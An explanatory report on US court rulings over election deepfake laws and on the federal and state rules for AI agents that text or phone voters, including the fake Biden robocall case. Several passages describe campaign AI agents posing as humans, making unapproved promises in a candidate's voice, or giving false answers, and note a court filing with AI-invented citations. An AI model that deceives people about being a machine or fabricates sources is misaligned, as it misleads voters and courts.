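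Shortly before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey, who had about 58,000 Twitter followers under the name Ricky Vaughn, posted images that looked like Hillary Clinton ads and told her supporters they could vote by text message. Federal prosecutors charged him under a law from the 1870s against conspiracies to deprive people of their rights. A jury convicted him in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. In July 2025 the Second Circuit reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy, and it did not decide whether the Constitution protected his posts. Prosecutors would not need to prove a conspiracy under a state law written specifically against false voting information.

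### When the state can require a notice

Most deepfake laws require a disclaimer, which is a form of compelled speech. How strictly a court examines that requirement depends on who has to speak and about what.

Rules for commercial ads are the easiest to defend. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe him no fees. Ohio wanted the ad to add that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court sided with Ohio because states can require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and is not unduly burdensome. This lenient test does not cover campaign ads, because they are not commercial.

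Rules requiring political ads to identify their sponsor face an easier test than strict scrutiny. The government has to show only a substantial relation between the rule and an important interest. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) allowed corporations to spend unlimited sums on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld a rule that made the group Citizens United identify itself in television ads for its film about Hillary Clinton. The Court reasoned that voters can judge a message better if they know who is speaking. It had earlier protected an individual's anonymity in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), ruling for Margaret McIntyre after Ohio fined her $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court described anonymous pamphleteering as an honourable tradition.

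The Court was much less tolerant of notices about a message's subject in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to tell clients about state-funded services that included abortion. It also required unlicensed centres to disclose in their ads, in up to 13 languages, that they had no licence. The Court ruled against both requirements. A billboard that said only "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice, which could have obscured the slogan.

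An AI disclaimer resembles each of these notices in some way. It is factual, like the lawyer's statement about costs, and can be as short as a "paid for by" line. But it concerns the content of the message, and a speaker may feel that it weakens that message. The Supreme Court has not decided which test applies to AI disclaimers.

### The challenges so far

The main rulings and pending cases are below. Judges found that two of the laws violated the First Amendment and were also void for vagueness, because people could not tell what they prohibited.

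| Law | Latest reported step | Ground | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655, duties on platforms | Blocked for X and Rumble, August 2025 | Section 230 | California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit |
| California AB 2839, ban on speakers | Blocked for the named plaintiffs, August 2025 | First Amendment, vagueness | No appeal ruling reported |
| Hawaii Act 191 | State officials barred from enforcing it, January 2026 | First Amendment, vagueness | No appeal ruling reported |
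| Montana Senate Bill 25 | Ruling for the challengers, September 2026 | First Amendment | No appeal ruling reported |
| Minnesota's ban, challenged by Kohls and Franson | Eighth Circuit refused to block it, February 2026 | No abuse of discretion in denying early relief | In force |
| Minnesota's ban, challenged by X | X's motion denied, December 2025 | No standing | In force |
| New Mexico HB 182 | Motion for an injunction, August 2026 | First Amendment, vagueness | No ruling reported |

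### Platforms and Section 230

California's AB 2655 would have required platforms with at least a million users in the state to remove some deceptive election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report and label others. John Mendez, a federal trial judge in California's Eastern District, blocked the law for X and the video platform Rumble (*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so he did not need to decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment.

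X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) recounts the reasons Mendez gave from the bench. He reasoned that publishers decide whether to take posts down and that adding a label is similar to editing, so the state could not hold a platform liable for failing to remove or label a post. He also thought compliance would be almost impossible. At least 866 people counted as candidates in the 2026 cycle, and no platform could be expected to know what each of them had or hadn't said.

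California argues on appeal that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no editorial discretion. If a reported deepfake meets the statutory definition, the platform must remove or label it. X replies that Section 230 forbids this kind of control, and that somebody still has to decide what meets the definition. Its brief cites a five-second clip that Kamala Harris's campaign posted in 2024. In it, JD Vance says that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union and that "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip ends before he adds that it doesn't fit him or Donald Trump. The footage is real, but the cut reverses his point, and X says it is unclear how the law would treat it. Under AB 2655, a platform could be taken to court for removing too little but would face no penalty for removing too much.

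X's reading of Section 230 follows a long line of Ninth Circuit decisions, though X has an interest in making the law look unworkable. The state has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 protects, so the law will be almost unenforceable unless the state wins the appeal. X filed its brief in March 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Section 230 does not protect a campaign that makes and posts a deepfake, because it covers only material that somebody else provided. Congress could amend Section 230 to allow laws like AB 2655, but an amendment would not remove the free-speech objections that Mendez left undecided.

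### California's ban on speakers

The dispute over California's AB 2839 began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", released a parody ad in which a synthetic Kamala Harris calls herself a "diversity hire" who may know nothing about running the country. Elon Musk reposted it, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal. In September Newsom announced that he had signed the bill to make it so, and Kohls sued the same day.

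AB 2839 covered realistic digital fakes of candidates, officials and voting equipment from 120 days before an election and, in some cases, until 60 days after it. Judge Mendez quickly issued a preliminary injunction, saying that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024). *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) made his decision final.

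The state's best argument was that AB 2839 applied only to material that a reasonable person would take for an authentic recording, so it did not punish mere error or opinion. The state described the law as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, much like the law of fraud or defamation. Mendez agreed that the danger was real, citing the robocalls in early 2024 that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote. He also accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections.

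Mendez did not accept the comparison between AB 2839 and laws against fraud and defamation. Fraud requires that someone rely on the lie and suffer an injury, and defamation law lets only the injured person sue. AB 2839 required only that a video be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and it let almost anyone who received the video sue, even against someone who had only reposted it. He thought people would use this power to harass speakers they disliked.

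He also thought the law favoured one viewpoint over another, because it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. Courts are especially hostile to laws that do this. It is also difficult to predict which videos will hurt a candidate. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might appeal to her supporters and repel everyone else, so whether it harmed her would depend on who saw it. At the hearing, the state's own lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody, which suggests that Kohls could hardly have been expected to know.

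AB 2839 allowed satire only with a notice saying the material had been manipulated for satire. The notice had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos. California compared it to the sponsor notices that the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*. Mendez instead applied strict scrutiny, citing *NIFLA*, and concluded that a compulsory label on a parody "would kill the joke". The state offered to drop the size requirement, but he objected that the remaining rule would still single out humorists for labels while leaving more harmful, humourless fakes without them. That objection would not apply to a law requiring the same short label on every realistic fake, although other parts of his reasoning would.

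The Eastern District of California named several alternatives to the state's ban. Candidates could use existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright. The legislature could limit the ban to falsehoods that actually intimidate voters or interfere with voting, or to checkable lies about when and where to vote. It could let only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue. Or it could leave speech unrestricted, pay for education about AI, and rely on fact-checkers and tools such as Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts.

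The injunction protects only Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs, who include the satirical website The Babylon Bee. It binds the attorney general and the secretary of state, so in principle a private citizen could still use AB 2839 to sue a campaign that was not part of the case. The campaign could cite Mendez's ruling, but a state judge would not have to follow it.

### Hawaii's nine-month window

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to distribute a realistic digital fake in an election ad with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. It applied from February of an election year until the general election. The Babylon Bee sued along with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels". Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled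 for them just before the 2026 period began, in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Hawaii argued that Act 191 did not cover satire, because no reasonable person believes it. Park pointed out that people had mistaken The Babylon Bee's stories for real news and that fact-checking sites had checked them for accuracy. The state also declined to promise not to prosecute the plaintiffs, which helped them show that their fear of prosecution was reasonable.

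The Act was broader than California's ban in some respects. It covered anything made with "digital technology", which could include trivial edits, and the state's lawyer conceded that it would apply to a private message seen by one person. Speakers could escape liability with a disclaimer, but in a video it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. If they had altered existing material, they also had to direct viewers to the original.

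Park objected to punishing people for a "risk" of harm, since a speaker would have to guess how an official might later assess that risk. The Act on its face treated helpful and harmful deepfakes alike, but she doubted it would in practice, because no candidates would sue over a deepfake that helped them.

Hawaii's fallback argument was that most applications of the Act would be constitutional because much of what it restricted was already defamation. But Park reasoned that if defamation law already covered the worst deepfakes, Hawaii had to explain why it needed another law, and the state offered no evidence that existing ones were inadequate. She added that Hawaii already prohibits knowingly false information about how to vote or about a candidate's withdrawal. Her other alternatives were similar to those in California: factual replies, a public database of deceptive content, lessons in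 spotting fakes, and a right to sue limited to candidates who had actually been harmed.

In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as a victory for satirical commentary. The law lost even though it required proof of recklessness and exempted speakers who added a disclaimer, features that legislators might have expected to save it.

### Flags on a mailer in Montana

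The Montana case involved ordinary campaign mailers from a political committee rather than a comedian's video. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the mailers attacked state legislators' voting records. One set used AI to show candidates with pride flags and pronoun badges, to symbolise bills they had supported. Another criticised a candidate's support for a higher fuel tax by showing the candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. Candidates and their allies filed complaints under a 2025 law that restricts deepfakes in the 60 days before voting begins.

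The pump is plainly a cartoon, but the flags are harder to classify. According to Kiowa County Press, the committee added them to real photographs of the candidates, so a hurried reader might think the pictures were genuine. Even then, the reader would be wrong about what a legislator once held, but might still have a fair idea of how she had voted.

Just before a hearing in August 2026, the state's election regulator moved to dismiss the complaints. He told the court that the mailers were satirical and had not needed a disclaimer, KTVQ reports. The committee's lawyers continued the case because his view of three old complaints did not protect future mailers. Hansen reported in September, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, that Judge Susan Watters had ruled for the committee. The hearing was on a request for a preliminary injunction, so the litigation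 may continue.

Montana Code Annotated's *13-35-803. Injunctive and civil relief* (2025) avoids one of California's mistakes by letting only an aggrieved candidate or the candidate's party ask a court to stop a deepfake. That restriction did not save the law, perhaps because other people could still complain to the regulator. The regulator's change of mind also shows the problem with exempting satire. The committee faced complaints for months before an official told it that the mailers were legal.

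### Why Minnesota's ban is still in force

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, alongside Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who shared such videos. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, refused to suspend the law in January 2025. She found that Kohls had no standing, meaning no sufficient injury of his own, because nobody could reasonably mistake his labelled parodies for real footage. She also excluded a state expert's declaration on the dangers of deepfakes because it contained citations that an AI system had invented.

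On 9 February 2026, the Eighth Circuit upheld the trial judge's refusal to block Minnesota's deepfake law during the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency. MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) describes the ruling as finding that the trial judge did not abuse her discretion, which is not an endorsement of the statute.

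X brought a separate case against Minnesota in 2025. Provinzino paused its constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit had ruled on the Kohls appeal but let X argue that Section 230 overrides the state law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December she rejected X's request for an early ruling in its favour because it had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025) lists the decision). According to FindLaw, she saw no sign that X was likely to spread deepfakes recklessly or try to influence an election. X could point to an injury in California because AB 2655 gave platforms specific duties, but Minnesota's law is aimed at whoever spreads a deepfake and does not mention platforms.

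Minnesota's ban would be hard to defend if a court reached the merits. It has no exception for labelled deepfakes, so in that respect it restricts more speech than the laws that courts struck down in California and Hawaii. The Eighth Circuit, which would hear any appeal, struck down Minnesota's ban on ballot-question lies in *281 Care*. The state could reply that its deepfake law covers only realistic fabrications of a person's speech or conduct and leaves campaigns free to lie in words. But Kohls, Franson and X have all shown that a challenger can lose before a court considers the merits.

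### Would counter-speech be enough?

Mendez and Park both thought people could answer deepfakes with true speech, as Justice Kennedy had thought they could answer Xavier Alvarez's lies. Experts for California and Hawaii disagreed. They said deepfakes are "sticky", meaning people keep believing them, and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. One of Hawaii's experts added that deepfakes can lead people to dismiss real evidence, a harm that correcting individual fakes might not repair.

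The challengers' expert in Hawaii replied that written misinformation is also convincing and persistent, and also spreads quickly. He said studies show that crowd-sourced fact-checks reduce how much people share false posts. But fewer shares do not necessarily mean fewer mistaken votes, and a correction that arrives after election day is useless to the candidate. Neither judge really had to resolve this, because strict scrutiny puts the burden on the state. California had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that they would. Hawaii's expert agreed that education helps people spot fakes, and objected mainly that it would take more resources than a ban. Park answered with a line from *NIFLA* that states may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency".

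Kennedy's faith in counter-speech made sense for false claims about medals, because a database can show conclusively who has won one, but no similar record can show that a politician never said something. Counter-speech is also harder for a county commission candidate, who may have no reporter to call, than for a famous candidate, who can call a press conference and draw news coverage. Georgia's largest newspaper, for example, promptly reported that the Ossoff video was fake.

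The strongest argument for these laws is that a fake released in the last few days of a campaign leaves no time to reply. California and Hawaii weakened that argument by making their laws apply for much longer. A fake released in February leaves nine months for corrections, so a lack of time to reply cannot justify banning it. Texas's 30-day window would fit the argument much better.

Park counted the Act's reach into direct messages against it, because the state was policing conversations between individuals. But counter-speech is least effective against those messages, because neither the opponent nor a fact-checker will see them. A legislature could respond by covering private messages only when a campaign sends them in bulk.

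### Which laws have the best chance

Rules against false information about voting procedures are probably the safest, since both Mendez and Park pointed to them as an acceptable alternative. Such rules would have covered the fake Biden calls if the calls gave false information about voting, but they would not cover a faked confession.

Arizona's two-day procedure for declaring a video an impersonation looks unusually likely to survive a First Amendment challenge when applied to faked confessions. A public figure cannot use it to have the video removed, so the state silences no one. The procedure gives the candidate a quick, authoritative reply, which is a kind of counter-speech.

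Short AI notices on paid ads from political committees, like those California requires under AB 2355, are the next most defensible. They are closest to the sponsor notices in *Citizens United*, they apply to organisations that already have to file reports, and no official has to decide whether an ad harms anyone. However, they are difficult to defend in the Ninth Circuit. Mendez and Park both quoted that court's recent view that even a pure transparency measure faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech.

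The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asks a federal court in New Mexico to block a law that requires what the motion calls a "government-scripted" disclaimer on deceptive ads. A ruling against New Mexico would threaten laws in many more states than the rulings in California and Hawaii did, because most deepfake laws require disclaimers. Legislators would also have a difficult choice over the wording, because a notice that stays on screen throughout and states that the events never happened tells viewers the most but is also the kind a judge is most likely to find unduly burdensome. Michigan's deepfake law requires such a notice, along with a reference to the original recording, much as Hawaii's did.

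Courts are most likely to strike down outright bans. Texas's ban is more likely to survive than AB 2839 was, because prosecutors must prove that the sponsor meant to deceive voters, and it applies only shortly before an election. But Mendez read *Alvarez* to mean that an intent to deceive is not enough without a recognised harm. The Supreme Court has not decided whether winning a vote with a forged confession counts as such a harm.

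## What rules apply when an AI agent texts or calls voters?

The rules for AI agents that text or call voters come mainly from the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 and a few state laws. These rules are much stricter about AI voice calls than about text messages. Deepfake laws barely affect an agent that texts with a voter, because they deal mostly with fabricated pictures and sound, and the agent can win a vote without depicting anyone.

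### From a voter list to a conversation

A campaign begins with a list of mobile numbers, usually narrowed to the voters it most wants to reach. According to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist quoted by Javaid (2026) in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a person writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI begins texting once the voter replies. But Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes an agent, sold by the firm Convos, that sends the "starter texts" itself.

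The agent answers from material the client supplies, such as the candidate's biography, policies and events. Tom Carroll of Convos told Javaid that his agents reply within 30 seconds, in any language. Limiting them to approved material should reduce errors, but a language model can still misstate a document it is given. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win runs texting programmes for progressives, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. He worries that a chatbot will give false answers, or that people will goad it into saying "some pretty horrific things" in a candidate's name.

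That last risk is greatest when the agent writes as the candidate. Subtext, a texting company, sells such a product with the AI firm Akillion. It advertises instant replies "in the candidate's voice" and says a human staffer takes over sensitive or complex conversations. A voter who asks whether the candidate will keep her local clinic open could receive a promise the candidate has never seen.

The campaign also learns from each exchange. Convos's software tags every reply for sentiment, topic and level of support, according to a promotional item in *The Impact*, a newsletter from MFStrategies, a consultancy that worked with Convos when it was called PubSent. Subtext says its system adds every exchange to the voter's file and uses the conversations to choose audiences for later messages. A woman who asks an agent about the cost of her father's care has therefore told the campaign what worries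 her. She did so voluntarily, unlike someone whose data the campaign bought, but she probably didn't realize her question would be added to a file.

Convos encourages its clients to say in the first text that it comes from an AI agent, but does not require it. Its co-founder, Andrew Missey, told Campaigns & Elections that some people are more willing to reply and have longer conversations when they know they are texting with AI, though he called this evidence anecdotal.

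Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, thinks it is unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters at all. He told Javaid that a disclaimer would make it "a lot better" but would defeat the original purpose of political texting. Justice has a commercial interest in this view, since his company sells the older kind of texting, done by people. But some voters share his unease. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland resident who gets up to five political texts a day, said that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information, she would have "no idea who's on the other side of that".

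### The virtual assistant in Wisconsin

The best-documented use of an AI agent in an American election was in the April 2026 race for a ten-year term on the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) covers most of the details. Defend Our Courts, an outside group that had raised $5 million to support three Pennsylvania justices the year before, wanted to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Less than two months before the election, most residents were still unsure how to vote, so the group's co-founder Joe Bachman hired Convos to reach them.

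The group texted voters it had identified as undecided. One message asked whether the recipient had any questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters", and added, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions any time". Voters who replied reached an AI agent. According to Deseret News, Convos had trained it on Taylor's votes as a state legislator, her policy positions and the election details that voters asked about.

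Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that the assistant differed from ChatGPT because it relied only on data from Defend Our Courts. But software that can answer almost any question in any language almost certainly composes its replies with a language model, as ChatGPT does, so restricting its sources would not have guaranteed that every reply was accurate. The restriction would also have made the answers one-sided. Bachman said he wanted to educate voters, but an agent that has only one side's material is a poor guide to the other candidate. Voters know to expect this limitation from a canvasser, but they may not expect it from something called a virtual assistant, a name that banks and airlines use for customer service.

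The message was honest about using AI, and a voter who read it carefully could guess which side it supported. It was much less likely than a chatty text from "Sarah" to mislead voters about who was addressing them. The candidate, Taylor, had no control over the message. Her campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it could not control outside groups and that voters should "independently examine" the candidates.

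Defend Our Courts said it had texted more than 1.1 million people and that more than 10,000 had responded, a reply rate of about 0.9 per cent. That is close to the industry standard of about 1 per cent implied by Subtext, which advertises its peak response rate of 4.77 per cent as nearly five times the standard. The Wisconsin rate doesn't measure the agent's performance, because voters decide whether to answer the first text before the agent has said anything of substance. The agent then carried on more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, which would have taken a large team of volunteers.

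Taylor won easily, so a few thousand conversations could hardly have decided the race. The result also doesn't show whether the agent changed anyone's mind, a question researchers have tested with experiments.

Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called the practice a "slippery slope". He argued that campaigns could always spread misinformation, but that before AI it was very hard to do so at scale and respond to events almost in real time. Wisconsin Public Radio reported no false answers from the assistant, but an error in a private conversation would probably have gone unnoticed unless the voter complained.

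### How widely campaigns use them

Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025. It hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July, according to Javaid. Another firm, Vector Political, had by then sent 2.5 million texts during the year and held "20,000 to 30,000 conversations", or about one for every hundred texts, similar to the rate in Wisconsin.

Vector's Marty Santalucia also told Javaid that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, which seems inconsistent with his figure for conversations. If each text had gone to a different person, his firm would have had at least 125,000 replies. The firm may text the same people several times, or it may count only long exchanges as conversations. Santalucia said that 10 to 20 per cent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, which would be 12,500 to 50,000 people, a range that includes his figure. Many of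 the other replies may have just said "stop". Until firms define their terms, a campaign cannot use their reply rates to tell which firm is better at starting conversations.

Vendors' claims are hard to check, partly because their clients prefer not to be named. Santalucia said that candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and that nobody knows how the public will react. But Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, spoke to CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* days before the November election. Parsi described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people did not support. He said that using AI chatbots to text voters was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

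Parsi used the agent because he wanted people to "feel seen and listened to". That could be a good reason if someone on his campaign read what voters told it and he took account of it. If nobody did, the campaign would have deceived voters into feeling listened to, even if every reply was accurate and every message carried an AI notice.

Phone agents came first but have developed more slowly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in December 2023 that an agent named Ashley had made thousands of calls for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress. The Nation (2024) quoted a promoter of AI callers who expected to be making tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of 2023. But in April 2026, a Republican operative told Axios that persuasive phone agents were still in the future. Voters' dislike of robocalls may be one reason for the slow development, and the law is probably another.

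### Why calls need consent and most texts do not

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress passed it with recorded sales pitches in mind. In February 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* confirmed that the phrase also covers AI-generated voices, whether or not they copy a real person. The FCC reasoned that such a voice is artificial because no person is speaking.

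The FCC treats an AI agent that listens and answers no more leniently than a recording. It ruled out any exception for technology claimed to be equivalent to a live agent, relying on an earlier decision about "soundboard" calls, in which a human operator plays recorded clips in response to what the other person says. Having a human operator did not exempt those calls, so a campaign probably can't avoid the rule by having a volunteer supervise an AI caller such as Ashley.

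The FCC's ruling allows AI voice calls to mobile phones if the person called has given "prior express consent", which isn't needed in emergencies or where an exemption applies. Wisconsin Public Radio incorrectly describes the FCC as having made AI voice calls illegal. Consent must be in writing if the call contains advertising or telemarketing, but not if a campaign is only seeking votes. A supporter has consented if she gives a campaign her number on a sign-up form and agrees there to automated calls. Buying a voter's number from a data company does not give the campaign consent, and undecided voters are much more likely to be among those whose numbers were bought. FCC rules are looser for home landlines, where political groups can make a limited number of artificial-voice calls without consent.

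The Act lets people sue for $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully. If Defend Our Courts had used a synthetic voice to call 1.1 million mobile phones without consent, it would have risked damages of at least $550 million. Most voters hang up on such calls, so a campaign would have little reason to take that risk.

Since *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), trial judges hearing private lawsuits no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. They would probably still agree with it on AI voices. The FCC cites *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), in which a federal appeals court had already described artificial voices as including those created by AI. That case was about text messages, however, and the court held that silent texts do not use a "voice."

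Most AI texting falls outside the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FCC's ruling does not require consent to use AI to write texts. Texts to mobile phones need consent only if the sender uses an "automatic telephone dialing system", usually called an autodialer. The Supreme Court narrowed that term in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had sued over security alerts that Facebook texted to him although he said he had no account. The justices ruled against him because an autodialer must be able to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers, and Facebook had sent its alerts to specific numbers linked to accounts.

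Campaigns also text specific numbers to reach particular voters. A system that texts a list of undecided Wisconsin voters does not need to generate any numbers, so it is probably not an autodialer, however many texts it sends. Before *Duguid*, many texting firms had a volunteer press "send" for each message so that they could say no autodialer was involved. Having a person send the first text may partly be a holdover from that period. Whether a person or an agent sends it now matters much less legally.

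These rules are hard to defend as a way of protecting voters. A campaign needs a voter's consent to call her with a stilted synthetic voice that asks her to vote, but not to have a fluent AI agent text with her for an hour. The Act was meant to protect people from nuisance calls rather than to protect their judgment, and it limits those calls reasonably well.

### What a caller must disclose

Even if the listener has consented, an AI call must begin by identifying the business, person or other entity responsible for it, but this identification does not disclose that she is talking to a machine.

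The FCC tried to fill this gap in August 2024 with a second document under the same title (FCC, 2024). It proposed that callers disclose at the start of each call that they were using an AI-generated voice, and that anyone asking for consent to automated calls or texts make clear that these might include AI-generated ones. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the proposal. In October 2025, its members voted unanimously to consider loosening or dropping several older robocall rules (Kelley Drye, *Look Who's Calling*). A bill in Congress, H.R. 1027, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to emulate a human being (Congressional Research Service, *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*).

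The FCC's proposed rules on texts would have applied only to those sent with an autodialer, so *Duguid* would have excluded most campaign texts from them too. The proposal also left out calls from voters, because the Act covers only outbound calls. A campaign could therefore text voters from its list and invite them to phone a number where an AI agent answers. Neither step would require consent under the Act, and the agent would not have to say that it was a machine.

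### The fake Biden call

The FCC issued its February 2024 ruling less than three weeks after an AI robocall imitated President Biden. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people the caller believed were Democrats received a call in a cloned version of Biden's voice. It told them to stay home and "save your vote", falsely implying that voting in the primary would use up their vote in November. According to Democracy Docket's *New Hampshire Robocall Voter Intimidation Challenge*, some of the calls also displayed a phone number associated with someone else.

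Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. The recording was much simpler than Ashley because it could not converse, but the legal response to it is the best available evidence of how well the rules work.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. The fine was for disguising the origin of the calls, which breaks a separate law against deceptive caller ID. The FCC could have lawfully imposed the same fine if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

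New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had refused to recognise it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. Biden's name was not on the ballot, though supporters organised a write-in campaign for him. The case shows how a prosecution can fail over the details of a statute even when the defendant admits what he did, but juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not mean that state law permits such calls.

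The League of Women Voters and three individual voters had also sued Kramer and three companies involved in delivering the calls. The suit relied on the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two New Hampshire election statutes, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), which ended the case against two of the companies. Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs, says the judge refused to dismiss the case in March 2025 and that all three companies settled.

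Kramer never responded to the suit, and in November 2025 Judge Steven McAuliffe entered a default judgment and ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters, The Center Square reports. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Kramer called the suit a publicity stunt, said he would not pay, and said he had not responded because a jury had already acquitted him. But an acquittal does not block a civil suit, since a civil plaintiff needs less proof than a prosecutor and can rely on different laws. Kramer has also refused to pay the FCC's fine.

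Kramer did not contest the suit, so the plaintiffs never had to defend their legal theories against him at trial. The League of Women Voters called the case the first of its kind and said it had sued to protect voters from similar calls in future. Its settlements with the companies may do more to prevent such calls than the judgment against Kramer. He could ignore a court, but thousands of robocalls can't reach voters without a phone company, which has to answer to regulators to stay in business.

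### Must an agent say that it is a machine?

The laws in California and North Dakota do not seem to require campaigns to tell recipients in their first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Javaid reports that both states have such a rule, and it would be a useful one.

North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025), which passed both chambers with no votes against it, requires the words "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE" on some political messages. It covers images, audio, text and other content made with AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human". A text message that contains only words is very likely not covered, because it doesn't impersonate anyone visually or audibly and the bill exempts content that uses AI solely for "text generation".

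A lawyer who wanted to apply the bill to a texting agent could point out that its list of covered content includes "text". She could also argue that the exemption ends with the words "without creating a new impersonation of human likeness or voice", and that an agent called Sarah is such an impersonation. But "likeness or voice" more naturally refers to how a person looks and sounds. The argument would be much stronger if the campaign sent an AI-made photograph of Sarah with the text.

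A phone agent like Ashley, however, would audibly impersonate a human if it called a voter in Fargo, so the campaign would probably have to include the notice. The bill does not require the impersonated human to be a real person. It requires the message to state the notice "prominently" but does not specify when in the call.

California passed its bot law in 2018, when legislators were worried about fake accounts on social media. The law forbids using a bot to communicate with someone in California "online" to influence a vote, if whoever uses the bot intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The 2018 text defines a bot as an automated online account, and "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application. A chatbot on a campaign's website easily fits that definition, but a private exchange of text messages doesn't fit it well because nobody else can see it.

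Even if a court read "online" to include texts, the law would apply only if the campaign intended to mislead the voter about the bot's identity in order to deceive her about the content of the message. If "Sarah" gives only accurate information about a candidate's record, the campaign has lied about who is writing but perhaps not about anything else. A campaign that discloses the bot cannot be liable under the law, which gives campaigns a good reason to add a notice, but in 2018 the legislature did not require one in every first message.

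Javaid also mentions a New Jersey proposal that would require campaigns to tell voters when generative AI is giving them election information. Such a law would apply to the Wisconsin texts because it would depend on what the agent was doing rather than on whether it looked or sounded human. It might also apply to a person who sent out polling hours drafted by AI, though few voters would need to know that AI was involved.

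The table below applies these rules to three kinds of agent. Each works for a campaign and contacts voters who have not asked to hear from it, except on the website, where the voter starts the conversation.

| Rule | Agent that texts | Agent that phones | Chatbot on a campaign website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal robocall law | No consent needed unless the campaign uses an autodialer | Consent needed for mobile phones; caller must identify itself | Does not apply |
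| California's bot law (2018 text) | Doubtful | Doubtful | Illegal if undisclosed and meant to deceive |
| North Dakota's HB 1167 | Probably exempt | AI notice probably required | Probably exempt unless it has a human face or voice |
| New Jersey proposal, as Javaid describes it | Notice required | Notice required | Notice required |

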